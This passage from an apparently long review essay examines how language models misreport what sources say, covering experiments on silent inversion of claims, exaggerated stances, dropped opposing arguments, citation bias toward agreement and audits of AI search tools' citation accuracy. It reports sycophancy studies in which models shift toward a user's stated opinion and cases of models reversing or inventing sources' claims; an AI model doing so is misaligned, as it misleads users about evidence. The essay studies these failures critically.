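The models did much better on contested questions. When asked directly for a summary, every checkpoint faithfully reported at least 86.6 percent of the disagreeable documents in this group, such as one stating that immigration reduces the wages of native-born workers. The average gap was −0.4 points, compared with 16.8 points for factual and mathematical claims and 30.7 for safety-related ones.

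Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a source only when it has a confident belief of its own. The averages fit this conclusion, but the researchers chose the claims themselves and did not first ask each model what it believed. In one pair, they assumed that models accept the claim that the multiverse is "an untestable speculation that is not proper science". A model with no firm view on that claim would have a gap near zero, regardless of how it treats views it does reject.

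A gap near zero can also hide errors that have nothing to do with disagreement. After DPO, Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 5.6 percent of the contested claims it was supposed to reject and 5.9 percent of those it was supposed to accept, and these rates nearly cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Some of the inversions may be the judge's false alarms, since a check of 100 summaries can't rule out a false alarm rate of a few percent. If they are real, about one in 17 of these political and moral claims were reversed, which is a serious error rate for a research assistant.

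### Should a model report a dangerous falsehood?

A model could do real harm by telling a parent that a study "confirmed" the safety of stomach sleeping, so some interference with such a summary seems reasonable. But silently reversing the study's claim is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a separate disclaimer, which Zahraei and colleagues accept, would be enough to warn the parent.

Their rule is less convincing for milder failures. Readers learn the same two things from an appended correction as from a disclaimer, but only the disclaimer counts as faithful. This affects the results because 23.4 percent of Claude Sonnet's summaries of false factual and mathematical claims had appended corrections. The judge's instructions also count "according to the document" as hedging, although careful writers often use such phrases.

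Instructing a model to be faithful can remove useful disclaimers. Zahraei and colleagues told Gemma-3 12B to report only what the document states and add no judgment of its own. The model's rate of faithful reports on prejudiced claims about social groups fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent, because it stopped adding disclaimers and often failed in other ways instead.

The documents are also unusual in that they are short, they state falsehoods in the confident language of a research institution, and their claims have no real author. When Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, silent inversion fell to 2 cases in 4,592 responses. The models still failed to report 40.9 percent of the posts faithfully on average, but about two thirds of those failures were hedging. In this test, reasoning before answering lowered the failure rate to 30.5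 percent.

The posts averaged only 38 words and made their claims less forcefully. A long research paper with a confident but disputed conclusion falls between the two kinds of text, so neither result is a good estimate for it. The newest model in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026, so current assistants may behave differently.

### A resemblance to confirmation bias

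Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that fit what one already believes. Some of the citations Greenberg traced seem to show this bias, such as those that presented a mostly negative study as confirmation of the β amyloid theory. The models in FAITHCONFLICT also presented sources as closer to what the models had learned to treat as true.

The models' resemblance to a partisan reader is limited. They distorted political texts least, though we would expect a partisan reader to distort those most. Refusals and warning labels also look more like the result of training to avoid harm than like misreading. Zahraei and colleagues did not ask people to summarize the same documents, so their results can't show whether people would have done better.

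None of the three human causes of citation error explains this failure. The models had the full document, which stated the claim in three places, so they were not citing at second hand or working from only an abstract. The third cause, claims growing stronger in retelling, would turn "suggests" into "confirmed". The models instead changed "confirmed" to "claims" or reversed the claim, and they did so far more often when the claim was false.

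### Arguments and how strongly they are made

FAITHCONFLICT documents assert a claim but barely argue for it, whereas real arguments include concessions, rebuttals and degrees of support. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models preserve a position when they write an argument for it and then interpret that argument. A model first wrote an argument of up to 100 words for a given stance on a debate proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax". In a separate call, the same model read the argument and chose its stance from five options, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". Nine models did this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions.

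No model recovered the original stance more than 70 percent of the time, and the most common error was exaggeration. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.4 turned a moderate stance into a strong one about 82 percent of the time, but turned a strong stance into a moderate one about 0.5 percent of the time. All nine models leaned toward exaggeration, as would be expected from the human tendency to strengthen claims. Comparing the two rates guards against the problem of unequal group sizes.

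Reversals were much rarer in the better models. GPT-5.4 reversed the position of about 2 percent of the arguments that took a side, compared with about 22 percent for the much older GPT-3.5.

These rates combine mistakes in writing an argument with mistakes in reading it, and only the reading step resembles summarizing an author. To separate the two, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". Twenty were supposed to agree moderately, but most readers took every one as disagreement, so GPT-5.4 had reversed the stance when writing them. The readers recognized the arguments for moderate disagreement as moderate, but GPT-5.4 consistently read them as strong, a reading error that exaggerates the position. This comparison covers only one proposition.

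Liu, Bien and colleagues also noticed that reversals often occurred with negated claims and with words like "ban". Models sometimes mistook a cautious argument in favor for an argument against because it acknowledged counterarguments. If Lind had supported a higher national minimum wage but admitted that the evidence was thin, a summary might have described Lind as an opponent. The researchers didn't count these cases, so it isn't clear how common they are.

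### Dropping the opposition

A summary can also misrepresent a debate by leaving out one side. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measured this with debates in the European Parliament. They identified the arguments for and against each proposal in the original debate and in its summary, then gave each proposal a score. In simplified form, the score is

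strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − opposition)

Each argument starts with a weight of 0.2. Three independent arguments for a proposal give it a combined support of 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. With three arguments on each side, the proposal's strength is 0.5. If the summary drops two of the opposing arguments, opposition falls to 0.2 and strength rises to about 0.64, so a disputed proposal seems to have clear support even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

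In one debate, a proposal to continue a program for better regulation had a strength of 0.47. Its strength rose to 0.89 in Claude Haiku's summary, which kept only one opposing argument, and to 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's, which kept six. Across two debates, the models' summaries preserved whether a proposal had net support or net opposition in only 19 to 53 percent of cases.

Those percentages exaggerate the problem, because even a change that hardly matters, such as from 0.47 to 0.54, counts as a failure. If a summary only has to stay within 0.1 of the original strength, Claude Sonnet succeeded for 52 percent of the proposals in the first debate and 40 percent in the second. Claude Haiku succeeded for 30 percent in the first and none in the second. The scores also depend on Claude Haiku's classification of the arguments, which agreed with human labels only 68 percent of the time in a separate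 test. Cunningham and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and it is too small to establish a general failure rate.

Common measures of summary quality can also miss misattribution. In an invented debate in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a summary that kept nearly all the words but swapped two speakers' positions still scored 0.72 and 0.50 on two standard similarity measures, where 1 is a perfect match.

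### News, law and philosophy

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), which uses the largest set of real opinionated texts, compares news articles with summaries by AI tools built into web browsers. The summaries were more neutral than the originals for 34.9 percent of 752 pro-Democratic articles and 33.3 percent of 2,136 anti-Democratic ones. The paper treats this as a benefit, and it may be one for readers who want the day's events, but a more neutral summary could understate what a columnist argued. The figures don't separate summaries that lost an argument from those that lost only loaded wording. According to Liu, Bien and colleagues, the 2024 paper on the news summarizer P³SUM also found that summaries frequently change an article's political stance.

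Legal rulings are a good test of misattribution because courts often describe views they do not adopt. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests models on checking statements about Korean rulings. In one case, the court explained why a mortgage contract was void. GPT-4o accepted a summary that added a position the court had not taken, that treating such contracts as void is better in principle than treating them as voidable. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a different summary, which omitted the Supreme Court's rebuttal. These examples show that models can miss such errors when checking summaries, but not how often models make them when writing summaries.

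Evidence on philosophy is even scarcer. The philosophy section of *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, discusses machine-written philosophy, religious texts as benchmarks, and teaching. Tests of whether a summary separates a philosopher's own view from the views the philosopher rebuts are hard to find. None of the experiments above reports how often summaries make that error or misread irony. *AutoJourn* (2026), which describes a system for automated journalism, also reports finding no established benchmark for summaries that must preserve several opposing stances.

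### When the user states a view

The user's opinion could also distort a summary, because models tend to side with what a user says or implies. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) and many other papers call this sycophancy.

In a common test, a user states an opinion and the model then answers a multiple-choice question on the same subject. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses 300 such questions from each of three surveys, including one of philosophers, and counts every answer that matches the user's opinion as sycophantic. A model that ignored the user would still match that opinion about half the time on a question with two balanced options, so the count means little without a comparison.

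Other tests show more clearly that the user's view affects the model's answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), agreement with wrong answers rose sharply, to an average of 63.7 percent, when the user expressed an unsupported opinion. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent judgments of a post with their replies to the person who wrote it. Models that had partly disagreed with an opinion often agreed with it or took no position in the reply.

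The same habits could produce several of the errors defined earlier. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) says sycophancy can include leaving out unwelcome caveats and "certainty matching", in which a model adopts the user's level of confidence. If a user is sure that minimum wages never reduce employment, an assistant might drop Lind's "probably" (amplification) or leave out Lind's objection to a national increase (flattening).

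These experiments test a model's own answers, not its reports of someone else's position, so they don't establish that a model's summary changes with the user's opinion. A direct test would give a model Lind's passage twice and change only the user's message. One user would say that minimum wages destroy jobs, and the other would say that they don't. Both would ask what Lind found, and the two summaries should be the same.

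Existing studies come close to testing whether models misstate the contested arguments they summarize. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), people rate how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics match their own views, with and without their earlier conversations in the model's input, but there is no source text to check the explanations against. DeepTRACE, an audit of AI search tools, uses leading debate questions, but the tools choose their own sources. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) has models summarize fixed court rulings, but some of its prompts ask for a one-sided summary by telling the model to act as a lawyer and pick out the arguments that help a client.

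## Experiments on how models report disagreement between authors

A literature review has to tell readers which authors disagree. Leaving out a disagreement oversimplifies the critic's position. Researchers have tested whether models report such disagreements, both when citing from memory and when given the conflicting texts.

### Filling in a hidden citing sentence

The largest test of citing from memory is *Citing Less Critically*. Liu, Chen and colleagues took 1,746 papers from three language technology conferences held in 2025 and hid their 63,944 citing sentences one at a time. Each time, a model received the sentences just before and after the hidden one, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the hidden sentence cited. It had to name that many real papers and write a new sentence citing them. All the conference papers appeared after the models'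 training data ended, so no model could have memorized the missing sentence.

An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then labeled the human sentence and the model's replacement separately as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. It labeled 21 percent of the human sentences as supporting, 19 percent as contrasting and 60 percent as mentioning. All six models produced a smaller share of contrasting sentences than the human authors, and five produced a larger share of supporting ones.

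| Writer | Contrasting sentences, share of all | Human contrasting sentences that stayed contrasting |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

Depending on the model, 12.5 to 31.1 percent of the contrasting sentences became supporting, but only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of the supporting sentences became contrasting.

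One of the hidden sentences comes from a paper on collaboration between people and AI. The sentence before it describes how researchers have used theory of mind (ToM), the ability to work out what others are thinking, to improve reasoning. The hidden sentence contains the objection that language models "fail to achieve functional ToM", with a citation to a 2024 paper by Riemer and colleagues. In its place, GPT-5.1 wrote that models "can exhibit emergent Theory of Mind-like capabilities" and cited a 2023 paper by Kosinski.

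The new version lacks Riemer's objection, so a reader would think the evidence points the other way. GPT-5.1 didn't misreport Riemer, because it wasn't shown Riemer's paper or the sentence about it. It summarized Kosinski roughly correctly, although its sentence lacks the "may" in Kosinski's title.

### A lean towards agreement

Throughout the experiment, the models chose their own references, didn't read the papers they cited, and couldn't see the criticism they were replacing. The results show that models lean towards agreement when they write citing sentences, but not how often a model misreads a critic whose paper it has been given, which is the more important question for a research assistant.

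Liu and colleagues didn't ask other researchers to fill the same gaps, so it is hard to say whether keeping 35 to 51 percent of the contrasting sentences is bad. A human expert couldn't have seen the hidden criticism either, and someone unsure what belonged in a gap would probably write something neutral, which alone would make contrasting sentences rarer. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results seem to fit this explanation, since about two thirds of its sentences were neutral. GPT-5.1's results don't, because it wrote fewer neutral sentences than the human authors did and nearly twice as many supporting ones (41 percent).

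The gap between the two kinds of reversal mostly reflects GPT-5.1's general tendency to write supporting sentences more often than contrasting ones. If the model had ignored the surrounding text, and so couldn't have singled out criticism, but still written supporting sentences 41 percent of the time and contrasting ones 14 percent of the time, it would have turned 41 percent of the contrasting sentences into supporting ones and 14 percent of the supporting sentences into contrasting ones.

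Giving GPT-5.1 more information didn't help much. Liu and colleagues reran it on about 600 gaps, chosen so that a third of the human sentences were contrasting. Only 10 to 11 percent of GPT-5.1's sentences were contrasting, whether it saw just the neighboring sentences, the full paragraph, or the paragraph and the paper's abstract, and the figure was about 10 percent with live web search. The section heading did seem to matter. Relative to their own averages, the models contrasted far more than humans in sections on limitations, where criticism is expected, and less than humans in discussion sections.

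The judge's labels are decent but not excellent. On 90 human-written sentences, they matched the majority label of three human annotators 73 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a kappa of only 0.39, though it also found fewer contrasting sentences in the models' writing than in the human originals.

A judge might also read machine-written prose as friendlier than it is, so the annotators labeled GPT-5.1's replacements for 77 of the same gaps. By their majority vote, contrasting sentences fell from 26 to 18 percent and supporting ones rose from 37 to 55 percent. By Gemini's labels, contrasting sentences in those gaps fell from 35 to 19 percent, twice as large a drop. The drop the annotators found was about six sentences, so the human evidence for lost contrast is weak. The human evidence for added support is stronger, because the rise was about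 14 sentences.

### How often human authors disagree in print

Liu and colleagues' definition of a contrasting sentence covers criticism, but also competing approaches and methods that the citing paper improves on. One of their examples describes a group of methods as "offering greater efficiency", and the criticism comes only in the next sentence. Much of the 19 percent is probably comparison of this sort.

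Open disagreement is far rarer. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) searched about 145 million citing sentences for phrases such as "no consensus" and "controversy", using only search patterns that had picked out real disagreement at least 80 percent of the time in a hand-checked sample. These patterns matched 0.31 percent of the sentences overall, 0.61 percent in the social sciences and humanities, and 0.06 percent in mathematics and computer science. The true rates must be higher, because the method misses disagreement worded differently. In immunology, 2.4 percent of more than 760,000 individually classified citations were negative, according to a study described in Physics Today's *Negative citations of scientific papers are rare* (2015).

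Human authors rarely cite a paper to criticize it, and the models did so even less often. This fits the prediction that AI systems share the human tendency to turn criticism into agreement, but the causes seem to be different. The human authors favored people they knew, citing themselves or a direct coauthor in 9.8 percent of supporting citations and 7.3 percent of contrasting ones. For the models, the figure never exceeded 1.6 percent and hardly changed with the type of citation, so loyalty to colleagues can't explain why they favored supporting citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this preference may be related to sycophancy, but they didn't test it.

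Human reviewers can also obscure a disagreement by leaving out the other side, as Greenberg found in the β amyloid literature. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, a study of reviews on diet and heart disease, reaches a similar conclusion. The reviews seem to disagree because their authors chose different sources, not because they read the same evidence differently. Part of the question for AI systems, too, is which papers they choose.

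### Famous papers and their critics

Models tend to cite well-known papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examines the real references that ten models gave. The median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the four fields had 50 to 100. That comparison overstates the difference between models and people, because human authors also tend to cite highly cited papers. Those in Liu and colleagues' experiment cited works with several hundred citations on average.

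The models still favored highly cited work more than human authors did, especially when they agreed with it. In supporting citations, the papers they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers humans chose. The gap was much smaller in contrasting citations, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B chose less-cited papers than humans did. Humans used their most recent references for contrast, about two years old on average, while the models' contrasting references were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than that. Training data that ends too early explains some of this age difference but not all, since contrasting citations still had the largest age gap when Liu and colleagues counted only works from before 2024.

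A critique is always newer than the paper it criticizes and often less cited, so a model that favors older and more famous work will tend to find the original claim and miss the reply. The theory of mind example fits this pattern, since GPT-5.1 cited a 2023 paper where the human authors had cited a skeptical one from 2024. But none of these researchers paired critiques with their targets and counted how often a model cites each. A search tool might also behave differently from a model working from memory.

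### Left and right in the same pile

In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2024) gave models both sides of a disagreement, so the models did not have to recall the critics' views. They used 907 topics from The Flip Side, a publication that collects political commentary. For each topic, a model received about ten unlabeled passages, half from the left and half from the right, in alternating order. The model had to write one sentence stating the left's view and another stating the right's.

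Six political science students rated 80 summaries from each of three models, along with the human-written ones from The Flip Side. They judged whether each summary was right about the side's position, about how strongly the side held it, and about how much its writers agreed with each other. GPT-4o scored higher than the human writers on all three measures, but its summaries were twice as long, which gave it more room for detail. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored lower than the human writers on all three.

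The models' main weakness was treating a few passages as the whole side. In the human summary of one topic, the right "applauds" Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court. Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-4o all wrote that Republicans had followed the rules or norms, which defends the confirmation but sounds less pleased about it. All the models took more of their wording from the first passage than from later ones. They also took less from passages with very many or very few emotionally charged words. Deas and McKeown suggest that such passages may express unusual views, which are harder to fit into a summary.

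These models are now old, and the task required them to include at least something from each side. A user who asks for a summary of the debate does not give the model that requirement.

### Studies that contradict each other

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave newer models two to four abstracts at a time and asked whether the studies conflicted. In one set, some studies of rats report that the hormone ANP stimulates the release of renin, an enzyme involved in blood pressure, and others report that ANP inhibits it. Zhang and colleagues call this a substantive conflict because the abstracts don't explain the difference. If the studies had used different kinds of cells and this explained the results, the conflict would be only apparent.

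On average, eight models recognized 50.6 percent of the substantive conflicts and classed 34.9 percent as merely apparent. They classed 29.7 percent of the apparent conflicts as no conflict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models systematically underestimate conflict.

The evidence that models lean towards reporting agreement is weaker than it looks. A substantive conflict is already the most serious category, so a model can't overestimate one. Apparent conflicts are a fairer test, because a model can err in either direction. The models labeled 47.8 percent of these correctly, underestimated 29.7 percent and overestimated at most 22.5 percent, which is only a small lean towards agreement. They also failed to recognize agreement in about a fifth of the sets where the studies were compatible. The best model on this task, GPT-6.1 Terra, was right 79 percent of the time overall with its reasoning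 turned off.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to answer the underlying question. For substantive conflicts, a good answer had to pick the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. Even when the models had the type of conflict and the rule for handling it, they reached the human reviewers' conclusion only 4 to 34 percent of the time. In 69 percent of the failures, the model didn't favor any conclusion.

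Reporting that the rat studies disagree is a failure if the user needs a decision, but a good answer if the user wants to know what the authors found. The models also usually covered the important evidence on both sides, so they don't seem to lose many dissenting studies when given only a few short abstracts.

Disagreement is harder to report across a whole literature. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools all 102 articles from an earlier human review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The tools were NotebookLM, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. Each wrote a synthesis covering ten themes, including areas of agreement and disagreement. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written which.

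Both experts rated the syntheses as fairly accurate overall, but all three tools overstated how much the authors agreed. NotebookLM described one point as "absolute consensus", although the prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. One expert had led the human review and might be especially alert to disputes in this literature, but the other, who had no part in that review, also objected to "absolute consensus". Asking for "areas of agreement" may have made the tools more likely to report it, and a neutral question might have produced more careful answers.

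Two other mistakes could make agreement look broader than it is. The tools classified 40 to 79 percent of the articles that only mention the plume in passing as substantial discussions of it. An author who repeats a standard description in one sentence could then count as another researcher who had examined the question and agreed. One synthesis also repeated an error from several of the articles, describing the plume as a warm, moist layer of air. Carlson and Ludlam, who first described the mechanism in 1968, meant warm, dry air above a moist layer.

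### Do minority positions disappear first?

Repetition may be one reason a common view displaces a rarer one. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), an experiment called GroupQA found that paraphrases of the same information can persuade a model more than separate documents that support a claim. If ten papers repeat one laboratory's result and one paper reports a failed replication, a model could mistake the ten papers for ten separate pieces of evidence.

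The most direct measurement comes from a study of public opinion, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether their view differed from that of most people in the United States. Several models then summarized each set of opinions. A scoring model trained on human ratings estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

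People who said they held a minority view scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and these scored lower than the rest by about 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When they split the opinions at random in the same proportions, the two groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

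These gaps are small, and unpopularity may not cause them. Many people who felt they were in the minority wrote hesitantly, saying, for example, that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. A summary may leave out such opinions because they are vague. The scoring model is also imprecise, with a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, make the stronger claim that when sources conflict, language models average out the disagreement and let the majority view dominate. They cite Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, among other works, but each summary in that experiment covered a single text, so it can't show how models handle disagreement between texts. In their own experiment, which used film reviews, GPT-5 and one of the Qwen models handled conflicting reviews reasonably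 well, while smaller or differently trained models did much worse. But a critic who dislikes a film isn't arguing with the other critics, so it is unclear how far these results apply to scholarly disputes.

Models therefore seem to underrepresent minority views slightly, at least when they summarize public opinion. It is harder to say whether they also underrepresent critical views, because none of the experiments with several texts compared how often models dropped critics and supporters. Minority views and critical views are easy to confuse because critics are often outnumbered.

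A simple experiment could test whether a model omits dissenting papers because it favors the majority or because it favors support over criticism. The model would summarize five papers that support a higher minimum wage and one that opposes it, then five that oppose it and one that supports it, with the order shuffled each time. If it omitted the lone paper equally often in both cases, that would indicate the first explanation. If it omitted the lone paper more often when that paper opposed the increase, that would indicate the second.

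## Audits of AI search and research tools in use

The experiments described so far control what a model reads or what it has to write. In everyday use, an assistant finds its own sources, and nobody checks the result unless the user does. Auditors therefore put questions to finished products and compare the answers with the pages they cite. Three large audits of general-purpose assistants differ in who judges the answers and what is counted.

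### 761,495 citations from ten models

Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects such as law, medicine, cooking and programming. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they sent the question titles to ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Their instructions asked for an accurate, comprehensive answer and didn't mention citations, so each model cited in its usual way.

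The researchers then downloaded the cited pages. They gave GPT-4o-mini each page with the sentence or two that cited it, and the model assigned one of five labels. They named the resulting dataset CITETRACE.

| Label | Meaning | Share of citations | Closest of the five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | |
| Amplified | The claim is broader or more certain than on the page | 7.1% | Amplification |
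| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | Inversion |
| Misattributed | The claim comes from a side remark or a different context | 6.1% | |
| Fabricated | The page doesn't contain the claim | 24.5% | Unsupported citation |

The headline figure of 30.6 percent is the sum of the last two rows. Four fifths of it consists of claims that the judge could not find on the page. In most of these cases, the assistant credited a page with something its author never mentioned, which is a serious fault but different from reversing the author's view.

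Seo and colleagues found 8,269 contradictions in about 104,000 responses with citations. If each contradiction was in a different response, about 8 percent of those responses were affected, and the share is lower if some contained more than one. These figures count only the citations that the researchers could check.

The 1.1 percent estimate is also shaky. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.5 percent of 200 test citations, but only about 20 of those were contradictions. If the judge wrongly labeled one in a hundred non-contradictory citations as contradictions, those errors would account for nearly the whole 1.1 percent. It could also have missed some inversions by labeling them "fabricated", since a reversed claim doesn't appear on the page either.

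More importantly, few of the cited pages argued for anything. The judge classed 73.1 percent of them as neutral information and only 0.8 percent as pages that mainly express a view. Research papers made up 8.8 percent. An assistant is unlikely to reverse a page's position when the page only gives information, such as how to fill in a tax form, so the inversion rate could be much higher for essays, opinion columns and critical papers.

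### When "fabricated" means "not in so many words"

Seo and colleagues apply the label "fabricated" broadly. In one of their examples, a Grok model correctly described the layers of YOLO v1, a program that recognizes objects in images. The description came from the original 2016 paper, but the model cited a tutorial that doesn't include it, so the citation is clearly unsupported.

The other example is harder to defend. A user asked in what sense 99 percent of people infected with Covid have no significant illness. GPT-5 answered that if "significant" means death, about 99.4 percent did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave this the lowest score. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

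1 − 921,000 / 146,600,000 ≈ 0.994

The page doesn't state the percentage, but a reader can calculate it from the two numbers. It also estimates 7.5 million hospitalizations, which fits GPT-5's further claim that counting only deaths ignores millions of severe illnesses. A human reader would probably accept the citation. One example can't show how often this happens, but some of the 24.5 percent must be claims that a source implies without stating.

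Seo and colleagues also gave the judge only the first 50,000 characters of each page, so a claim from near the end of a long report would look fabricated.

### Differences between models

The share of fabricated and misattributed citations ranged from 12.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9 percent for GPT-5 mini. The two models from each company were within about 3 points of each other, except at Perplexity. The company averages were 12.9 percent for Anthropic, 28.2 for Perplexity, 31.9 for Google, 41.6 for xAI and 43.8 for OpenAI.

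Part of this spread may come from how Seo and colleagues collected the citing sentences. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, which place a citation marker in the text, they took the two sentences before the marker. If the marker belongs only to the second sentence, the judge may have checked the first against a page not cited for it. For Anthropic, they list a field named "cited_text" as the citing text. In Anthropic's interface, that field normally holds a short extract from the cited page, not the model's own words. Seo and colleagues describe what they scored as part of the answer, so they may have handled this correctly. If they scored the extracts instead, they checked pages against their own text, and Claude's low rates mean very little.

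Comparisons within one company avoid this problem. Perplexity's Sonar had a rate of 34.1 percent, while Sonar Reasoning Pro, which reasons before answering and cites less, had a rate of 18.0 percent. Reasoning did not lower xAI's rate, which was 40.5 percent without it and 42.6 percent with it.

The models with the fewest fidelity failures were not the ones that chose the best sources. GPT-5 took 41.8 percent of its citations from official institutions, and only 8.0 percent of its sources were unsuitable for the subject by the researchers' standards, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Claude Haiku's sources were unsuitable 30.1 percent of the time. None of the ten models did well at both choosing suitable sources and reporting them faithfully.

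### Pages that would not open

Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3 percent of the cited web addresses, which accounted for 63.2 percent of the citations. About half of the failures were pages that blocked automated visitors or needed a full browser to display, and about a quarter were PDFs and other documents in formats the software couldn't read. Discussion forums had the highest failure rate, at 67.9 percent, but academic sites also had a failure rate of 37.0 percent.

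The researchers call their failure rates "conservative lower bounds". That description makes some sense for unsuitable sources, because many of the missing pages were forums and blogs, but it doesn't apply to fidelity. The data don't show that assistants misreport a page more often when a crawler can't open it, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 30.6 percent. The missing PDFs matter most for scholarly use, because most people read papers as PDFs.

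The paper also puts the share of users who encounter a misleading citation at "up to 96%" in the abstract but "up to 90%" in the introduction. The detailed results support the higher number, since 96.1 percent of responses from the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast contained at least one failure. But this is a share of responses, not of users, and it includes citations that were faithful to an unsuitable source or to one written for a different purpose. The highest figure for fidelity failures alone is 91.8 percent, for the same model, and the lowest is 35.6 percent, for Claude Haiku.

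### Comparing every statement with every source

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked whether a cited page supports its sentence and whether the assistant cited the right page out of those it listed. They collected 303 questions, 168 about debated subjects and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. They used browser scripts to put the questions to nine public search and deep research products, and the published results date from August 27, 2025.

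A language model splits each answer into statements. The researchers then build two matrices, each with one row per statement and one column per source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites. The support matrix records which sources support each statement, according to a language model that reads the full text of every source.

Here is a small invented answer about minimum wages, with both matrices combined in one table.

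| Statement in the answer | Lind | Okafor | News article about Lind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small increases probably did not reduce employment in two states. | Cited, supports | | Supports |
| Okafor wants a higher national minimum wage. | Supports | Cited, supports | |
| Small increases reduced staff turnover. | Cited | | |

Two measures follow from it:

citation accuracy = citations to a supporting source / all citations = 2/3

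citation thoroughness = citations to a supporting source / all supporting pairs = 2/4

A third measure is the share of statements that no source supports, which here is one in three. The answer would lose points for thoroughness because it doesn't cite the news article for Lind's result. But leaving out that article is better for a reader who wants Lind's own words, so a high thoroughness score isn't always desirable.

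If the answer had said "Lind calls for a higher national minimum wage" and cited Lind, the matrix would show a citation without support, as it does for the sentence on staff turnover, even though the first sentence reverses Lind's view and the second invents a result. The sentence "Lind examines Okafor's proposal" would count as accurate, although it leaves out Lind's position.

The table shows the results for five deep research modes and, for comparison, GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

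| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

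In their abstract, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent. The low end seems to come from Gemini, whose accuracy is 50.3 percent in their results table but 40.3 percent in the text. One of the two figures is presumably a typing error.

GPT-5's citation accuracy was 31.4 percent in one mode and 79.1 percent in the other, so a rate measured on one product doesn't represent GPT-5 in general.

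Other numbers in the table don't fit together. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or roughly six citations per answer. If 58 percent of those were accurate, an average answer had three or four citations that supported their statements. But the judge classed only about seven of the 30 statements as relevant, and if 97.5 percent of those had no support, an average answer had less than one relevant statement with support. The accurate citations could belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant, but its instructions describe sentences with citations as almost always relevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem.

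The judge is only moderately reliable. On 100 pairs of statements and sources, the correlation between its support labels and human ones was 0.62. It could also label a statement as partially supported, which a yes-or-no matrix can't represent. An overstated finding is a typical case of partial support, so the matrix has to count it as either supported or unsupported, and amplification can't be identified from the results.

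### A one-sided answer can be faithful to every author

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call an answer one-sided if it has no statements supporting the position implied by the question, or none opposing it. By this standard, deep research modes gave one-sided answers to between 54.7 and 94.8 percent of the debate questions. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged about 142 statements, yet more than half of those on debate questions included statements for only one side.

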